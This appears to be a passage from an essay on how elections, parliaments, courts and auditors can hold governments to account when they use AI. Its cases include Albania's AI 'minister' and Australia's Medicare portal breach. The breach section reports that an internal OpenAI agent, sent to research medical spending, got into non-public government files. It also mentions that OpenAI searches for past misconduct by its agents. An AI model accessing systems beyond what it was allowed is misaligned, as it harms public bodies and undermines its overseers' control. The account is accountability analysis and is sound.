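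Such a contract works only when a company serves the model. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it may have no supplier to question and must answer for the whole system itself. When a security service builds a model into its own work, the named official may answer only to the ruler who gave the orders.

Robodebt had ministers and department heads with discretion and careers to lose, so meeting Schmitz and Bryson's condition would not have been enough to stop it. It most obviously lacked the last step in Kun's sequence. When a tribunal rejected averaging, it cancelled one person's debt, and the system kept applying the rule to everyone else. The royal commission recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions that raise serious legal problems and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions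 and consider giving an independent body the power to audit them.

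## Whether elections, parliaments, courts and auditors can still do their work

A tribunal deals with one applicant's case at a time. Auditors, higher courts, parliament and, in the end, voters have to judge whether an office has treated thousands of others the same way and whether the minister should have bought the system.

How well each institution copes depends on whether it learns of the problem in time, whether somebody must answer to it, and whether it can force a change. The tribunals that heard Robodebt appeals learned of the problem in time and somebody had to answer to them, but they could not force a change.

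### Elections and an AI "minister"

Voters learn about a faulty system late, and only if a journalist, a court or the opposition tells them. They vote only every few years, and on a government's whole record. They also can't vote out a model, so they need a politician to hold responsible for it. If there is one, an election can lead to an inquiry. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt began in August 2022, three months after voters removed the government that ran the scheme. But Dutch voters kept Mark Rutte in office despite the childcare benefits scandal.

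In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an AI-generated "minister" with an actor's face and voice, to handle public procurement. He argued that leaving officials less discretion over tenders would reduce corruption, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions there, according to the government's description, reported in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

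24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The judges held that a tool cannot take over a power that the law gives to an official, so Diella has no legal power to make decisions, even though its title suggests that it awards contracts.

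Two presidential decrees had made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella. The court said that when an authority uses AI, responsibility stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges refused to accept technology as an excuse for avoiding that responsibility. They also said that people must supervise such systems and be able to suspend one if somebody might have tampered with its data.

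These statements came in a case that the government won. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had asked the court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request without deciding whether the appointment was constitutional. It reasoned that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that it could review. It also found that the members could not bring a dispute over constitutional powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided whether the appointment was constitutional, and that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility.

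The appointment of Diella, Albania's virtual minister, still stands, Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports, but ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the court did not confirm that it was lawful. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice were used for Diella, has brought a separate case because she had agreed to their use only for the website's assistant.

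Albania's opposition knew about Diella from the start, because the government advertised it, and Rama is clearly accountable for it. But the opposition had no way to force a change, and the next parliamentary election may not be until 2029. Parliament's powers over ministers are also of little use against an avatar. Diella gave a speech there in 2025, which angered opposition members, but nobody can make it explain a tender, so they have to ask Rama.

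### Objectives that outlast an election

Replacing a minister may change little if the AI system keeps pursuing the aims an earlier government gave it. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that buys one AI platform to coordinate its traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budget. After early successes, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually moves to neighbourhoods already performing well. More police go where records show more incidents, and because they are there, they record still more.

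The harm comes from choices somebody made before the platform went into service about what it should maximise, not from a malfunction. Residents complain to the politicians they elected, but by then the choices are fixed in the design and no official can fully explain them. Santoro calls it an "oversight fallacy" to think that a person who checks the results at the end can make up for this. He wants legislatures to limit what a system may optimise before an agency buys it, and agencies to write those limits into the contract. The system would also have to pause automatically when its results fell outside an expected range.

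The reply is that a written objective is easier to contest than the habits of an office. Suppose the platform scores road repairs out of 100 for efficiency and for need, and weights efficiency by *w* and need by 1 − *w*. One street scores 90 for efficiency and 20 for need, and another scores 50 and 80. With *w* at 0.7, the first street gets 69 points and the second 59. At any *w* below 0.6, the second street comes first. A councillor who knows this can campaign for a *w* of 0.5, and a new administration can introduce it in an afternoon. In an ordinary repairs department, perhaps nobody can say how far the engineers favour the streets whose residents complain loudest, and a new mayor could spend years trying to change that habit.

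The reply holds for this example only if the city publishes the weight and the supplier's contract lets the city change it. A platform that sets its own intermediate goals may also be pursuing something that appears in no document. And a model trained on an office's past decisions may have picked up habits that nobody wrote down, in which case the software applies them rigidly and the public cannot inspect them.

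### A parliament and the Medicare portal

Parliaments are better able to find things out than voters, because they can question ministers, call witnesses and ask for documents. Australia's parliament did all three in 2026, after an AI agent got into a government health portal. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it accessed non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The files included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

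Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
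| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a law and a regulator |
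| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and messages |

Parliament and the public found out 97 days after the breach. Nobody noticed it for up to 54 of those days, only OpenAI knew for the next 29, and the news took the last 14 to pass through the Australian government. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also told reporters that the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

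At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI had looked only because of the Hugging Face break-in. If someone had been running an open-weight model at home, no security team would have searched its records, and nobody would have had a reason to write to Services Australia.

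The committee got answers from OpenAI, though not from Sam Altman. He declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel an American who stays at home. But Kwon flew in and apologised. He said that the company had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone, and now accepted that it should have given notice with the facts it had. Asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers, he said that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had since changed its practice and told the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

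The documents became public because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. They show that the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. A briefing for the minister described the incident as low impact, which seems fair, and as having no implications for regulation, which proved wrong within two months.

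The power to force a change belongs to the government and its majority, and so far they have mostly made promises. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by their own agencies but have not published the full review. They plan a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks. They are also considering an offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and conceded that reporting is voluntary for now. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

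The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that none of them changes the law by itself. The government's bill is due in 2027. Under one recommendation, if the law forces a company to disclose possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that disclosure to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. The authorities would learn about incidents earlier but might be able to punish fewer of them, as with the anti-corruption inquiry into Robodebt.

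AI could also make parliaments better at this work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that the US Congress could use a model to search the huge records behind agencies' rules, pick out the assumptions that matter and show how the results would change under different ones. Legislators would then depend less on interest groups to alert them to problems. This would help when the record is hard to read through, but in the Medicare case the whole file was about 100 pages and the difficulty was getting hold of it.

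### Courts and the "scrutable state"

A court has to wait for somebody to sue, whereas a parliamentary committee can pursue whatever interests it. American judges have also stopped examining much of what they could examine. Caputo traces this change to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Governments need experts to manage complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow what the experts do. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges have therefore come to check whether an agency kept a record, gave reasons and followed the procedure, rather than whether it reached the right answer.

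The procedures then became a problem too. Caputo gives the example of a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air, which altered one number but took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. He argues that the Supreme Court has been responding to this by moving power from expert agencies to bodies that the public can identify. Most recently, in June 2026, it ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of those agencies from dismissal by the president. He thinks the court is right that government is hard to understand, but that its remedy will leave government less able to cope.

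Caputo would prefer to make government "scrutable", so that outsiders can understand a decision and tell who is responsible for it. He has three proposals for agencies that use AI:

- Each agency would keep a dossier on every important system, covering its purpose, data, test results, changes, supplier and the official in charge.
- A change to the model that significantly altered its decisions would count as a change to the rule, and the agency would have to give notice and explain it.
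- Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had tested the system to a set standard. Challengers could still win by finding a flaw that the auditors had missed.

He acknowledges that all of this is still procedure, but he also makes the bolder claim that AI could eventually let courts review the substance of decisions again. Nobody can check whether a claims examiner's stated reasons are her real ones, and she may not know herself. If researchers could show that a model had pursued only lawful aims and used only relevant facts, a court could rely on that and demand less paperwork. He calls this speculative, and the limits of testing and interpreting models, described earlier, support his caution. A court could already order a cruder check of substance by having an agency rerun old applications with only the applicants' nationality changed.

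Caputo's argument also depends on how much work auditing takes. If an agency made a million decisions a year and a person needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours. An audit of the whole system that took 20,000 hours and stayed valid for a year would need about an eighth of that time. But if the supplier changed the model every month and each version needed a full audit, the audits would take 240,000 hours, more than checking every decision. Caputo accepts that his dossier will just be more paperwork if the work of auditing rises in step with complexity.

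Auditors also have to check the right thing. An auditor who compared a few hundred of Robodebt's debts with people's payslips would have stopped it, but they would have passed it if they had only checked the software against its specification, because it did what its designers wanted.

### What a court can demand to know

Suppliers often refuse to reveal how a system works because rivals might copy it. Caputo proposes that courts examine the secrets privately, with the challenger's experts present where appropriate. He would not let a system decide people's rights if it is too secret for anybody to evaluate. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers largely avoids the problem, because it can hand the model to the court's expert.

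In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag people for possible fraud. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it. The judges held that the law authorizing SyRI breached the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked.

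In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data to reach its result. The firm could not meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula, but it might do so by explaining how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that part of the answer was a trade secret, it had to show that part to a regulator or a court, which would weigh the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

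Caputo differs from the European approach in trusting audits more than traditional explanations of AI decisions. He doubts the value of requiring agencies to give such explanations, because a plausible one may have little to do with how the system reached its result. But suppose an audit shows that a system is right 97 per cent of the time. If it makes a million decisions a year, 30,000 people will get a wrong one, and each will need to know what went wrong in her own case. Caputo does want agencies to give refused claimants individual explanations, which AI could draft, with every statement checked against the file. People need audits to find out whether a system treats one group worse than another, and they need individual explanations to find out, for example, which document to send.

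A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for organisations to shift responsibility to each other. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could not have explained the score, and the agency would not have had to. The same reasoning might apply to the benefits office if its officials nearly always follow the model's recommendation. In 2022 the court also held that an EU law on airline passengers' data, which requires checks against criteria set in advance, rules out systems that change those criteria on their own.

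Courts are therefore good at holding someone accountable, but they are slow and hear only from people who know they have a case. The Austrian customer won the right to an explanation in Austria in 2019 but was still trying to enforce it when the dispute reached the Court of Justice. When judges find a system unlawful, cancelling every decision it has made could leave millions of people waiting for new ones. Caputo thinks judges should often order repairs to the system while its old decisions stand, unless it systematically refused people who qualified.

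### Who chooses the auditor

Much of this depends on auditors, and the history of company accounts suggests that it matters who hires them. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it upset Enron. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of choosing the auditor, and set up a board to inspect auditors.

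AI auditing has few such protections yet. Illinois law requires outside audits of the largest developers. California registers auditors of AI systems, publishes their details and takes complaints. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. The same month Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

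| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can compel an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit law | The developer | The developer | The state |
| California's register | The company under audit | The company under audit | Nobody, unless another law requires the audit |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator | Depends on the agreement | Nobody |
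| Australia's planned regulator | The law would give the task to the AI Safety Institute | Not yet settled | The regulator, if parliament passes the law |

Embedded evaluators have the best access, but their arrangement is among the easiest to end, because a developer that invited them can ask them to leave. They may see a danger months before a parliament or a court could hear of it, yet have no duty to tell anybody outside. To address this, the Australian committee proposed that the law require "employee-like access" for evaluators, and according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, it also wanted to require evaluators to report risks and incidents to the government. Developers that train their models abroad could satisfy the rule through other countries' AI safety institutes.

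METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models. This arrangement removes one source of pressure but would be hard to extend to a whole industry, because somebody has to pay for staff and computing. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find people able to test advanced models and investigate serious incidents. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day just to search its own records for past misconduct by its agents.
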